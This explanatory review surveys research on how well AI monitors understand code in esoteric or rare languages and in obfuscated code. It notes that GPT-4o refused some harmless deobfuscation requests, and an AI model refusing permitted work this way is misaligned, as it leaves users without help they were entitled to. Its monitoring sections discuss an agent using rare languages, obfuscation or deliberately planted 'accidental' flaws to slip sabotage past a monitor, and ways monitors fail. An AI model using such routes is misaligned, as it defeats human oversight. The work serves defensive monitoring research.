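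*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on solving 80 short programming problems in five esoteric languages. The problems come in four difficulty tiers of 20. The easiest tier includes adding two numbers, and the hardest includes merging two sorted lists. A solution counts only if it passes all six of the problem's tests.

The researchers estimated how rare each language is by counting the repositories, or shared code projects, that carry its tag on GitHub. Python has 684,596 and Brainfuck has 2,028, or about 338 Python repositories for each Brainfuck one. Tagging is optional, so the counts are too low for every language, and the ratios are only a rough guide to what was in the models' training data.

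| Language | What its programs are like | Tagged repositories | Python repositories for each one | Best score by any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands that change numbers in a row of memory cells | 2,028 | 338 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks count | 125 | 5,477 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Commands on a grid, which the computer can follow in four directions | 86 | 7,960 | 11.2% |
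| Unlambda | Functions applied to other functions, with no variables | 25 | 27,384 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | A play whose dialogue does the calculations | 11 | 62,236 | 2.5% |

In Python and JavaScript, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems, and Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B missed one in each language. In the five esoteric languages, the best result was 9 out of 80, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98. All nine were in the easiest tier, and no model solved a harder problem in any of these five languages with any prompting method tested.

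### Examples, feedback and tools

Zero-shot prompts included documentation for the language, and few-shot prompts added three solved examples. Five models attempted 80 problems in each of five languages, making 2,000 attempts per condition. The main results add up to 26 solutions without examples and 31 with them, a gain of 0.25 percentage points, though Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8. Their statistical test found no reliable difference between the two conditions.

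Feedback helped more. In a third condition, the researchers ran each program, showed the model the output and any error messages, and let it revise the program up to five times. The total rose to 46 solutions, including 17 from GPT-5.4, which had produced 6 without examples. But the feedback also included the tests' inputs and correct outputs, which the models had not seen in the first two conditions, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the tests.

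The last two conditions kept the feedback. One added a second model to criticise each failed program, and the other split the work into separate steps for planning, coding and criticism. Neither did better than feedback alone, perhaps because a model with little training in the language can't offer much useful criticism.

Sharma and Chopra also tried coding agents, which can run programs as they work. The *EsoLang-Bench* project page gives early results for two of them, Codex and Claude Code, which scored about twice as high as models with prompting alone. Codex solved 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems, the highest score in any of the languages at the time.

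A few months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) reported much better results in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They gave six agents the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. The agents could edit files, run programs without limit and submit three answers per problem. After each submission they learned how many hidden tests they had passed, but not what the tests were.

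| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80% | 80% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70% | 80% | 15% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5% | 5% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5% | 11.3% |

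GPT-5.4 failed every Whitespace problem when it could only answer prompts, but solved all 80 when it had tools. Its earlier score of zero therefore did not reflect a fixed limit on what it could do.

The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly, then tested and corrected those Python programs. When they had to write Brainfuck directly, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. GPT-5.4 did about as well with generators written in JavaScript or Rust as with those in Python.

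Weaker agents gained almost nothing from a written description of the strategy. When given a library of working Python helper code that contained no solutions, Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to 64, and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53, but Haiku 4.5 rose only from 4 to 7. Extra test runs likewise helped only the agents that could already use them.

Sharma and Chopra planned to retest models on new problems every six months, starting in November 2026.

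### Rare, or hard by design?

A model might fail at an esoteric language such as Brainfuck because it has seen little of it, or because the language makes simple tasks laborious even for people who know it. The difference matters because some rare languages are clear and practical, including several that malware authors have adopted. If models fail only at languages designed to be difficult, the problem for monitoring is much narrower.

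Sharma and Chopra accept that the benchmark is hard "by construction", and even call the exotic syntax the more important of the two causes. In an appendix, though, they argue that difficulty alone cannot explain such low scores. They offer four kinds of evidence:

- AI systems have solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which are much harder than these 80.
- AI systems have also made new discoveries in mathematics and algorithms.
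- Models remain accurate in languages such as Rust, which are less common than Python but still widely used.
- On a separate mathematical task, accuracy declined gradually as problems became more complex, and did not drop straight to zero.

The objection is that solutions are hard to express in Brainfuck, and the first two points don't address it. They concern whether models can solve the 80 problems, which nobody doubts because the best models solved them all in Python. Rust is a closer comparison, but it is both more common than the esoteric languages and designed for practical use, so it cannot separate the two causes. The gradual decline appeared in a task unlike programming in a strange language. Sharma and Chopra themselves say that a proper test would need an invented language of constant complexity and models with different amounts of training in it.

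Their results also don't fully fit the scarcity explanation. They report that GPT-5.4 usually wrote valid Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs that did the wrong thing, whereas most of its programs in the other three languages failed before they could start. They link this split to scarcity and place Befunge-98 among the better-represented languages, but by their own count Whitespace has more repositories. The project page also gives a different breakdown, in which most Shakespeare programs started and then crashed.

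The work with agents adds evidence for the difficulty explanation. GPT-5.4 solved 50 fewer Brainfuck problems when the researchers prohibited it from writing programs to generate the code, although the ban did not change what the model had learned about the language. Sharma and colleagues attribute the drop to bookkeeping, because writing Brainfuck directly requires remembering what each memory cell holds. A Python generator can keep track of this with named variables.

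Research on models' internals also suggests that a model can represent the solution to a problem without being able to express it. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026), researchers copied the internal state from a model processing an algorithm in one language. From that state, the model could write the algorithm in many other languages. If a model stores algorithms in a form that several languages share, the main difficulty with an unfamiliar language is translating into it.

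Translation should be easier when a new language resembles a familiar one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Wang, Amjith and colleagues, 2025) tested models on four other esoteric languages, including Minipy and Pyth. The researchers had a model attempt problems, checked its solutions by hand, and put the correct ones into later prompts as examples. Accuracy rose from 16.67% to 30.82% on one set of Pyth problems and from 51% to 65% on one set of Minipy problems.

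Sharma and Chopra attribute the larger gain in Wang and colleagues' study to its languages' similarity to Python, which their own five languages lack. Wang and colleagues also chose examples that solved similar problems, whereas Sharma and Chopra used the same three easy programs throughout. An operator could give the monitor programs that resemble the one under review, with explanations, but neither study tested whether such examples help a model read code.

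### Practical languages with little public code

FORM is a language for symbolic algebra. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, without documentation, no model produced a valid FORM program for any of 100 tasks. The largest model tested on those tasks, GLM-5.2, has 756 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Scarce training data can therefore reduce scores to zero even in a language designed for practical use.

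The result also depends on the task. GLM-5.3 completed 46.9% of a separate set of 32 problems without documentation, and GLM-5.2 completed 40.6%. These problems needed less specialised knowledge of FORM. The researchers judged the answers against a written rubric, so these scores are not directly comparable with the scores of zero.

COBOL poses a similar problem because many organisations still depend on it, but little COBOL code is public. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) concludes from earlier research that larger models alone will not close the performance gap for such languages, and that carefully chosen training data often helps more. Waiting for the next general model may therefore not fix a monitor's weakness in a particular language.

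Among languages that models know reasonably well, the differences are smaller and harder to interpret. *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) found lower scores in OCaml, a language popular in universities, than other researchers had reported for beginners' problems in Python and Java. But the OCaml study also graded code quality and used multi-part problems, and it describes the comparison as indicative.

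In *What's the best programming language for coding agents?*, Luu tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same task in different languages. Agents received the specification of the zstd compression format and had to write a complete decoder without access to the internet or the tests. Programs in more popular languages tended to be more correct and cheaper to produce, though Luu calls the correlation only weak to moderate. Relatively obscure languages did worse, and Luu suspects this is because AI companies put less effort into creating training tasks for them. Luu also warns that even closely related tasks can give quite different results.

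### Writing a program and reading one

These scores measure how well models write programs, not how well they detect harmful ones. Detection is easier in one respect, because a monitor can sometimes reach the correct verdict from a single detail, like the suspicious Windows command in the 39-language study, whereas a model has to get every detail right to write a program that passes every test. But a monitor also has to deal with whatever code it is given, and a model writing its own program can choose a simple approach and avoid commands it does not understand. A model that writes 11% of programs correctly might therefore recognise far more than 11% of harmful ones, or fewer.

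Studies of how well models read code mostly use common languages, and a language's popularity does not predict the results well. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025) measured how well models find security flaws in seven languages. The best model was most accurate in Go, at 80.8%, and least accurate in Python, at 66.3%, although models have seen an enormous amount of Python. *SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI coding tools, found that models detected flaws best in Java, less well in C++ and worst in C, which is also very common.

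These gaps may have little to do with how familiar the models are with each language, since programmers make different mistakes in different languages and some mistakes are harder to spot. Finding accidental flaws is also a different task from recognising programs written to do harm.

Models do not fully understand code even in common languages. *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could work out from source code which functions would call which others when a program ran, and checked their answers against recorded runs. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 72.9% out of a possible 100% across Python, JavaScript and Java. Any errors a monitor made because a language was rare would add to errors like these.

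Giving a monitor a manual for an unfamiliar language may not be enough for it to understand code in that language. The closest test of this is *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026), in which researchers gave openly available models a program together with the formal rules of its language. The models had to decide whether the program would run without breaking a rule and, if not, name the rule, such as the one against dividing by zero. They tended to rely on what they had learned in training instead of the given rules. They did especially badly when the researchers swapped or disguised keywords, so that familiar symbols no longer had their usual meanings.

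This suggests that an unfamiliar language could be a particular problem when it resembles one the model knows, because the model may misread it without noticing. Resemblance to Python probably helped models with Minipy and Pyth, but resemblance does harm when code means something different from what it would in the familiar language.

Some parts of code review depend less on the language. *Scrouting* (2026) describes a small model that searches a codebase for the files relevant to a task. Its developers trained it on four languages and tested it on nine. It had a higher F1 score on the six languages it had not trained on (0.630) than on the three it had (0.455). The developers think the model transfers general habits, such as following links between files. They caution against concluding that training made no difference, because two of the trained languages, JavaScript and TypeScript, may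 be harder to search. The base model had probably also seen the other six languages in its general training. Still, a monitor that can find the important file is more likely to know where to look closely, even if it then struggles to interpret the code.

### When the agent and the monitor share a weakness

An agent that uses a rare language to confuse a monitor has to write working code in it. If the agent and the monitor run on the same model with the same tools, the language hampers both. GPT-5.4 without tools could solve only the simplest problems in any esoteric language, so a longer harmful program would probably not have worked. Some esoteric languages also limit the harm a program can do. Brainfuck's eight commands can read input and print output, but none of them opens a file or contacts a server. Another program has to act on what the Brainfuck program prints, and the monitor can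 examine that program too.

If the agent and the monitor are both weak in a language, the monitor may even have the advantage, because it can raise an alarm without understanding all of the code, while the agent has to write a program that works. The monitor loses this advantage if it approves code it cannot understand.

An agent may also not share a monitor's weakness in rare languages. In the experiments by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-5.4 with an interpreter and unlimited test runs solved nearly every problem in languages where it had almost always failed without them. An agent usually has such tools because it needs them for its ordinary work. A monitor that receives only the finished code can't test its interpretation, even if it uses the same model as the agent.

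Differences between models can have the same effect, and ordinary benchmarks may not reveal them. On SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used test of fixing real software, GPT-5.4 scored 78.2% and Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8%. In the four esoteric languages, GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% and Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%. An operator who compared only the SWE-Bench scores might assume that either model could check the other's work. The study tested no monitors, and a model that writes Brainfuck badly may read it better, so the size of any gap in monitoring is unknown. To measure it, an operator would have to test the monitor on the languages the agent can use.

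A monitor's task also depends on how much of the agent's work it can see. In one case, Opus 4.6 wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program to add two numbers, and it failed. The agent then wrote a Python program that generated a 24,500-byte Brainfuck version, which passed every test. A monitor that saw only the final version would have had 13 times as much Brainfuck to interpret. A monitor that could read the whole session would also have had the Python program.

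## How obfuscation changes a model's search for security flaws

Obfuscation can make a program look unfamiliar even in a language that a model knows well. Researchers have mostly measured its effect on models that search for security flaws, which are mistakes an attacker could exploit, such as a missing check on who may withdraw money. Li and colleagues catalogued 19 obfuscation techniques and tested how they change what models find.

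### Fifteen models and 565 flawed files

The researchers took 565 files with known flaws from public collections: 128 in Solidity (a language for blockchain programs), 143 in C, 84 in C++ and 210 in Python. They left out files longer than 500 lines. GPT-4o then rewrote each file in 12 ways, some of which combined several techniques, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Fifteen models from four families (Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and OpenAI) searched both the original and rewritten files for flaws.

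Each file had one target flaw, and each model's report received a score from 1 to 4:

- **1:** the model reported no flaws.
- **2:** it reported flaws, but not the target.
- **3:** it reported only the target.
- **4:** it reported the target along with other flaws.

Scores of 3 and 4 counted as success. Li and colleagues say in one place that success required naming the right type of flaw, and in another that it also required the right location. A 4 is not better than a 3, since the additional reports may be false alarms. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the 15 models tested, assigned the scores, and the researchers checked its grading on 100 cases.

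Every file contained a flaw, so the study cannot show how often obfuscation makes a model raise an alarm about sound code.

### Losses and gains

Testing 15 models on 12 rewritten versions of each of 128 Solidity files gave 23,040 comparisons with the original code. In 2,475 of them (10.7%), the model missed a flaw it had found in the original. In another 8.1%, or about 1,870, it found a flaw it had missed in the original. The net loss was only about 600, or 2.6%.

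The other languages also show large changes in both directions. The first column below is the average starting rate of all 15 models, and the last is the losses divided by that average.

| Language | Found in original code | Found, then lost | Missed, then found | Share of found flaws that were lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 58% | 10.7% | 8.1% | about 18% |
| C++ | 19% | 9.2% | 6.4% | about 48% |
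| Python | 17% | 7.5% | 6.7% | about 44% |
| C | 15% | 8.4% | 7.1% | about 58% |

Models found far more flaws in Solidity than in the other three languages before obfuscation, so they had more detections to lose. Li and colleagues call Solidity the most sensitive language because it had the highest share of losses and gains, but once a model had found a flaw, obfuscation was much more likely to hide it in the other three languages. A drop of only one to three points in the overall detection rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will still find a particular flaw.

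The three classes of obfuscation had broadly similar average effects. Two examples from each language show how much the results depended on the model.

| Language and model | Original | Layout | Data flow | Control flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity, o3-mini | 89% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Solidity, DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 81% | 81% | 78% |
| C++, DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 16% | 18% | 15% |
| C++, Qwen2.5-32B | 12% | 18% | 18% | 16% |
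| C, DeepSeek-R1 | 29% | 25% | 27% | 20% |
| C, GPT-4o | 16% | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| Python, GPT-4o | 27% | 20% | 24% | 20% |
| Python, DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 27% | 27% | 22% |

Some individual results were much worse than these averages. One control-flow change cut DeepSeek-R1's detection rate in C code from 29% to 5%. The rewriting may have caused part of such a drop by accidentally removing the flaw, which is why the hand checks matter.

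### Why detection sometimes improved

Li and colleagues suggest that obfuscation can remove misleading surface cues. For example, a reassuring function name might lead a model to assume that the function performs a safety check. Without the name, the model has to look at what the function does.

A different kind of test gives this idea some support. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, asked small, openly available models to predict the exact output of 20 short functions, a task where a model cannot improve its score by raising more alarms. Llama-3.1-8B was right 15.6% of the time on the original code and 23.4% after the researchers replaced meaningful names with uninformative ones. They think mild changes may discourage superficial pattern matching. However, 20 functions is a small sample, and most of the models gained little or nothing.

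Some of the gains could come from models reporting flaws more often. Li and colleagues also used a looser rule that counted any report of a flaw as a success, even if it named the wrong one. This rule raised the average success rate on the original Solidity files from 58% to 98%. Obfuscation rarely lowered these looser scores and often raised them. Qwen2.5-14B reported a flaw in 39% of the original C files, but in 80% after one layout change. A model that reports flaws in twice as many files will probably name the right one more often, even if it understands the code no better.

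The researchers conclude that models can usually still confirm that a flaw exists in obfuscated code but struggle to identify it. The first claim gives the models too much credit, because a model that flagged every file would have scored 100% under the looser scoring rule.

### False alarms on safe code

An earlier and much smaller test, *Digital Camouflage* (Böke and Torka, 2025), did include safe code. Böke and Torka gave three models 20 flawed and 20 safe C functions. They compiled the functions into an intermediate form, between source code and machine instructions, and obfuscated that form. Each model judged each function three times, and the majority verdict counted.

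| Model | Flawed functions flagged before | Flawed functions flagged after | Safe functions flagged before | Safe functions flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

After obfuscation, the models Böke and Torka tested flagged a combined 50 flawed functions, up from 46, while their false alarms doubled from 21 to 42. These counts mostly contradict the paper's claim that obfuscation makes models label flawed functions as safe. Claude Sonnet 4 caught the most flaws in obfuscated code, but it also flagged 70% of the safe functions, so its verdicts became much less informative.

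False alarms and misses can also rise together. *AttackonCTF* (2026) tested models on hardware designs with security flaws. In one set of results, full obfuscation cut the detection rate from 83.3% to 54.3% and accuracy, which also penalises false alarms, from 67.2% to 15.5%. The paper argues that the models had been looking for differences from familiar designs instead of analysing security, so each cosmetic change gave them another difference to report.

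### Model size and reasoning

Li and colleagues report that models with fewer than 8 billion parameters were more likely than larger ones to miss flaws after obfuscation that they had found in the original code, and that increasing size beyond 8 billion helped little. The evidence for a boundary at exactly 8 billion is weak, because only two of the models with a published size were smaller, and both had 7 billion. One of the study's summaries even says that larger models were often less stable. This may be partly because a model that finds more flaws in the original code has more detections to lose.

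A small drop in score under obfuscation can mean that a model was already failing before the code was obfuscated. In Le and colleagues' own test, the weakest models scored around 5% on original code, and their scores changed little as obfuscation increased. SmolLM3-3B, one of the two strongest, fell from 45% to 33% under the heaviest obfuscation.

Some of the 15 models were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. According to Li and colleagues, these generally did better on clean code, but those in the Qwen and Llama families were more likely to stop detecting flaws after obfuscation. The study's detection rates give little support to the claim about clean code. Six of the reasoning models have an ordinary counterpart of the same size, which gives 24 comparisons across the four languages. The reasoning model's detection rate on clean code was higher in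 8 of them, lower in 13 and equal in 3. The claim may be based partly on o3-mini, a reasoning model that had the best score in Solidity but no ordinary counterpart in the study.

Later work also suggests that more reasoning does not reliably help. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock et al., 2026) tested four models released between July and November 2025 at both their default and high reasoning settings. The high setting helped one model somewhat, slightly hurt two and barely affected the fourth.

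### Coding agents

Li and colleagues also tested two coding agents, GitHub Copilot running on GPT-5 and Codex running on GPT-5-Codex. In each language, they chose the five files where obfuscation had most reduced the number of detections by the 15 models and the five where it had most increased it.

The agents usually found more flaws than the models alone, both before and after obfuscation, but obfuscation still affected their results. Codex found all five flaws in the original versions of the Solidity files chosen for heavy losses, and an average of 78% of them across the 12 obfuscated versions. Li and colleagues call the agents "substantially more robust" in their discussion, but write in one of their summaries that obfuscation affected agents and ordinary models almost equally.

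The comparison favoured the agents in two ways. The researchers chose half the files because the 15 ordinary models had done badly on them after obfuscation, and the agents used newer models. To separate the model's effect from that of the software around it, the researchers ran DeepSeek-V3 inside Copilot. It did about as well as DeepSeek-V3 alone on the Python files and worse on some of the C++ files. They concluded that the underlying model mattered most, but each group had only five files, so a single file changes a score by 20 points.

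### Results for newer models

Newer models have since replaced the three that Böke and Torka tested and all 15 in the main study, including GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The closest follow-up on current models, *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), uses a harder task. Agents were told that a C or C++ project contained a flaw and asked for an input that would trigger it. They could read the source code but not build or run the project. An answer counted only if the input crashed the flawed version and not the repaired one, so an agent could not succeed by guessing the type of flaw.

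The research began with the accidental discovery that agents often found a flaw in one version of a project and missed it in the next, although the code behaved the same and the flaw was still there. In the networking library Mongoose, a small reorganisation that moved some of the code caused an agent to follow false leads until its budget ran out.

Zhu and colleagues then tested such rewrites systematically, using 21 kinds of change that developers commonly make, collected from records of real software projects, and six standard changes from earlier obfuscation research. They ran each project's own tests on the rewritten code, compared its outputs with the original's on many other inputs, and confirmed that the known flaw could still be triggered. They tested seven models in nine combinations with different agent software.

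On average, the agents succeeded on 32.8% of the original projects, 26.9% after the standard changes and 19.1% after ordinary developer changes. Among the strongest models, Claude Mythos 5.2 fell from about 48% to 22% after developer changes, and GPT-6 Sol running in Codex fell from 53.3% to 32.2%. The main test used only projects that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved, but its success rate also fell from 66.7% to 36.6% on eight other randomly chosen projects.

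Gains were much rarer than in the study by Li and colleagues. Only three of the nine combinations improved under any of the developer changes. One likely reason is that an agent gets no credit for extra alarms when it has to produce a working input.

Even with four times the usual budget, GPT-5.6 Sol did about 20 points worse on rewritten projects than on the originals, and at its highest reasoning setting it did 25 points worse. The researchers also let it normalise the code, rewriting it into a clearer form, before searching. When they told it which change they had made, normalising recovered most of the loss from standard changes but only 3.5 points of the loss from developer changes.

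The agent software around the model mattered more than Li and colleagues had found. GPT-6 Sol succeeded on 53.3% of the original projects in Codex, 30% in Claude Code and 20% in DeepSeek's agent software. In all three, developer changes cut its successes by about two-fifths. Better agent software raised the success rate on the original code but did not make the agent less sensitive to how the code was written.

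The effects are smaller on other tasks. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on repairing known bugs in large projects after the code had been randomly rewritten. Success rates fell by at most 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. Some agents maintained their success rate by doing more work, which raised costs by up to 23%. The agents started with a description of the bug, which probably helped them find the relevant code.

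Honarvar and colleagues gave agents 16 security puzzles, each with a secret to recover. The agents solved 98% of the original puzzles and 97.3% after the researchers renamed everything in the code. The rate fell to 64% when the researchers combined several kinds of added code, and to 28.4% when they ran the puzzles through a dedicated obfuscation tool. Current agents can therefore handle many superficial changes, at least in small programs, but not every combination of changes.

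### From accidental flaws to deliberate harm

None of these experiments tested whether a model can recognise a program written to do harm. An accidental flaw is often an omission, such as a forgotten check, and a model has to understand the surrounding code to notice it. Malicious code has to do something, and a single suspicious action may reveal it, so obfuscation could interfere less with its detection.

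These studies more closely resemble monitoring when an agent sabotages software by deliberately leaving a flaw in it, because the monitor has to find the same kind of mistake that the studies tested. The agent can also plausibly call the flaw an accident.

A malicious author could also cause larger losses than these experiments measured. Li and colleagues applied the same list of changes to every file, and Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite the code without telling it where the flaw was. Mahmud and colleagues chose their changes at random and describe the resulting losses as a lower bound, because someone who picked the most damaging versions would cause losses at least as large.

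However, heavy obfuscation can be easy to notice, and a monitor could treat it as suspicious. Li and colleagues did not ask their models whether the code looked obfuscated, so their scores do not measure this possible defence. There is some evidence that models notice tampering. When Mahmud and colleagues inserted misleading code into too many files, agents often detected it and restored the original project. They could do this because they had access to earlier versions of the project, which a monitor reading a new program would not have.

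A model can notice obfuscation without understanding the code. In one of the Python files, DeepSeek-V3 running in Copilot noticed the obfuscation but did not report the flaw. This was scored as a failure, although a monitor could have passed the file to a person. Ordinary developer changes don't give a monitor that warning, because the rewritten code looks like any other code.

A monitor would then have to notice that it had failed to understand the code. In the puzzles of Honarvar and colleagues, 97.9% of failures came from agents running out of tokens, and only 1.1% from repeated wrong answers. An operator can see when an agent runs out of tokens and respond. By contrast, in a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs on rewritten code from Zhu and colleagues' tests, 80% ended with an input that triggered nothing, and failed runs produced less text on average than successful ones. The puzzle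 agents could run code to test their ideas, which may explain part of the difference.

Zhu and colleagues also told their agents that a flaw was present. A monitor usually isn't told whether the code has one, so it could stop searching just as early and approve the code.

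## Recovering what an obfuscated script does

A monitor that cannot follow obfuscated code could try to undo the obfuscation first. This helps only if the readable version does the same thing as the obfuscated one. A language model can produce a readable program that behaves differently, and the monitor will then judge the wrong code.

### 36,260 programs with known originals

Malware from the internet rarely comes with its original source code, so there is usually nothing to compare a deobfuscated version with. In *JSDEOBSBENCH*, Chen, Jin and Lin (2025) therefore made their own test set. They took 1,298 readable JavaScript programs, each solving a different programming-contest problem, and put them through a popular free obfuscation tool. Using seven techniques, singly and in combination, they produced 36,260 obfuscated programs. The mildest technique deletes spaces, line breaks and comments.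 A more elaborate one, "self-defending", adds code meant to stop anyone from reformatting the program. The researchers also made 4,515 obfuscated malicious programs from real malware.

Six language models received each program with one worked example and had to return a readable version. For comparison, two free deobfuscation tools that apply fixed rules, Synchrony and JS-deobfuscator, did the same job. The researchers then checked four things:

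1. **Syntax.** The new version has to be valid JavaScript.
2. **Behaviour.** It has to give the right output for every test input from the contest. Malware has no such tests, so the researchers recorded what each malicious program did in a contained environment, such as requesting web addresses or writing files, and looked for the same actions after deobfuscation.
3. **Simplification.** The score is 1 − (length after deobfuscation / length before), where length counts operators, such as plus signs, and the values they act on. A program that shrinks from 1,000 to 600 scores 40%.
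4. **Similarity.** An automatic measure compares the new version's text, structure and data flow with the original's, as a stand-in for readability.

### Simpler code that behaves differently

The table gives averages over the seven techniques.

| Model or tool | Ordinary programs: same behaviour | Ordinary programs: simplification | Malware: same behaviour | Malware: simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
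| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 38% | 7.7% | 52% |
| Codestral | 84.2% | 36% | 22.2% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 64.3% | 27% | 25.0% | 29% |
| CodeLlama | 60.1% | 34% | 22.3% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1 | 43.7% | 20% | 9.0% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.0% | 25% | 3.1% | 64% |
| Synchrony (rules) | 83.5% | 22% | 86.2% | 17% |
| JS-deobfuscator (rules) | 84.0% | 2% | 84.1% | 8% |

On ordinary programs, the models preserved behaviour 62.6% of the time on average. Those that simplified the code most were generally also the best at preserving its behaviour. GPT-4o beat both tools on every measure except syntax.

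On malware, the models' average fell to 14.9%, and more simplification no longer meant a better result. Mistral-7B simplified malware the most and preserved its behaviour the least. The simplification score rises whether a tool removes clutter or the program itself, so an empty file would score 100%. A tool that returned every script unchanged would pass the behaviour check, and JS-deobfuscator came fairly close to doing that.

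Chen and colleagues see potential in the models' malware results because shorter code is easier for a human analyst to study. But if the shorter version has lost the harmful action, a monitor reading it could miss the malware. Still, the 14.9% figure probably understates how often the models' versions would reveal malware, because a version that crashes halfway fails the behaviour check but may still contain the suspicious command.

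Part of the drop comes from the malware itself, much of which was already obfuscated when the researchers collected it, so the models had two layers to undo. GPT-4o also refused many of the requests, apparently because its safety filter reacted to malicious code, and it returned valid JavaScript for only a third of the malware. It even refused some harmless programs that had only had their spacing removed. If a monitor refuses to read a file, its operator should not record that file as safe.

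Changes to a program's meaning were hard to spot, unlike other failures such as output that repeated the instructions or stopped at the length limit. One program joined three lines of input in the order third, first, second. The model misread two special characters as ordinary numbers, so its version was valid, tidy code that joined the lines in the order second, first, third.

Scripts that combined obfuscation techniques were harder to recover. With six techniques at once, GPT-4o preserved behaviour in 20.4% of programs, and the other models averaged 2%. The rule-based tools fell almost to zero with all seven, perhaps largely because of one technique, self-defending code. They passed only 2 of 1,298 behaviour checks on it, but nearly all of the checks on the other six.

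The six models date from 2023 and 2024, and current models probably do better, but deobfuscation is still not a solved problem. In Honarvar and colleagues' tests, agents running on models from late 2025 failed most of the puzzles that a dedicated tool had obfuscated.

### Finding a hidden address

A monitor may need only a single fact from a program, such as the address of the server that receives stolen data, rather than a working copy of the whole program. Security analysts call such traces indicators of compromise (IoCs). *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador, 2026) tested whether models could find them. The researchers inserted an IP address, which identifies a computer on a network, into each of 336 harmless JavaScript programs and then made 12 obfuscated versions of each. Five models had to answer "yes",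 "no" or "don't know" when asked whether the code contained an IP address, and give the address if they answered yes.

Some versions only encoded the address in Base64 or obfuscated the code around it. Others encrypted the address with XOR or AES-256. XOR combines each byte of the text with a byte of the key, and applying the same key again restores the text. AES-256 is a standard encryption method that is much stronger than XOR. Every encrypted version also contained the key and the decryption instructions, so a reader had everything needed to recover the address.

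| Version | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok-2 | Command-R7B |
|---|---|---|
| Address in plain text | 100% | 100% |
| Address in Base64 | 100% | 99% |
| Uninformative names | 100% | 98% |
| Added code that never runs | 100% | 95% |
| Heavy restructuring by an obfuscation tool | 100% | 0% |
| Address encrypted with XOR | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Address encrypted with AES-256 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
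| XOR with uninformative names | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| AES-256 with uninformative names | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| XOR with added code | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| AES-256 with added code | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| XOR with heavy restructuring | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| AES-256 with heavy restructuring | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

The percentages count "yes" answers, and they are approximate because the study's totals do not quite match them. Grok-2, for example, answered "yes" for 35% of all files, but it would have done so for 38.5% if it had found every unencrypted address. When the models answered "yes", four of the five gave the right address more than 99% of the time, and Gemini did so 87.7% of the time. In 206 cases, a model gave the address 192.168.17.101, which was not in the code.

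The sharp difference between Base64 and XOR probably reflects what a model can learn from examples. Base64 always encodes the same text the same way, and models have seen a great deal of it. XOR's output depends on the key, so the model has to do the arithmetic for each new case. For something as short as an IP address, a person could do that arithmetic by hand in a few minutes. AES-256 involves too many rounds of calculation to do by hand, but a computer can do them in a fraction of a second.

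Morales and colleagues' experiment does not establish their conclusion that current models lack the reasoning needed to follow decryption. The prompt allowed only a short answer in a fixed format, which left no room to work through the arithmetic, and the models could not run code. Newer models have since replaced all five that were tested. A monitor also doesn't have to do the calculation itself, because ordinary software can decrypt the text before the model reads the file, as Noirot Ferrand and colleagues' tool does.

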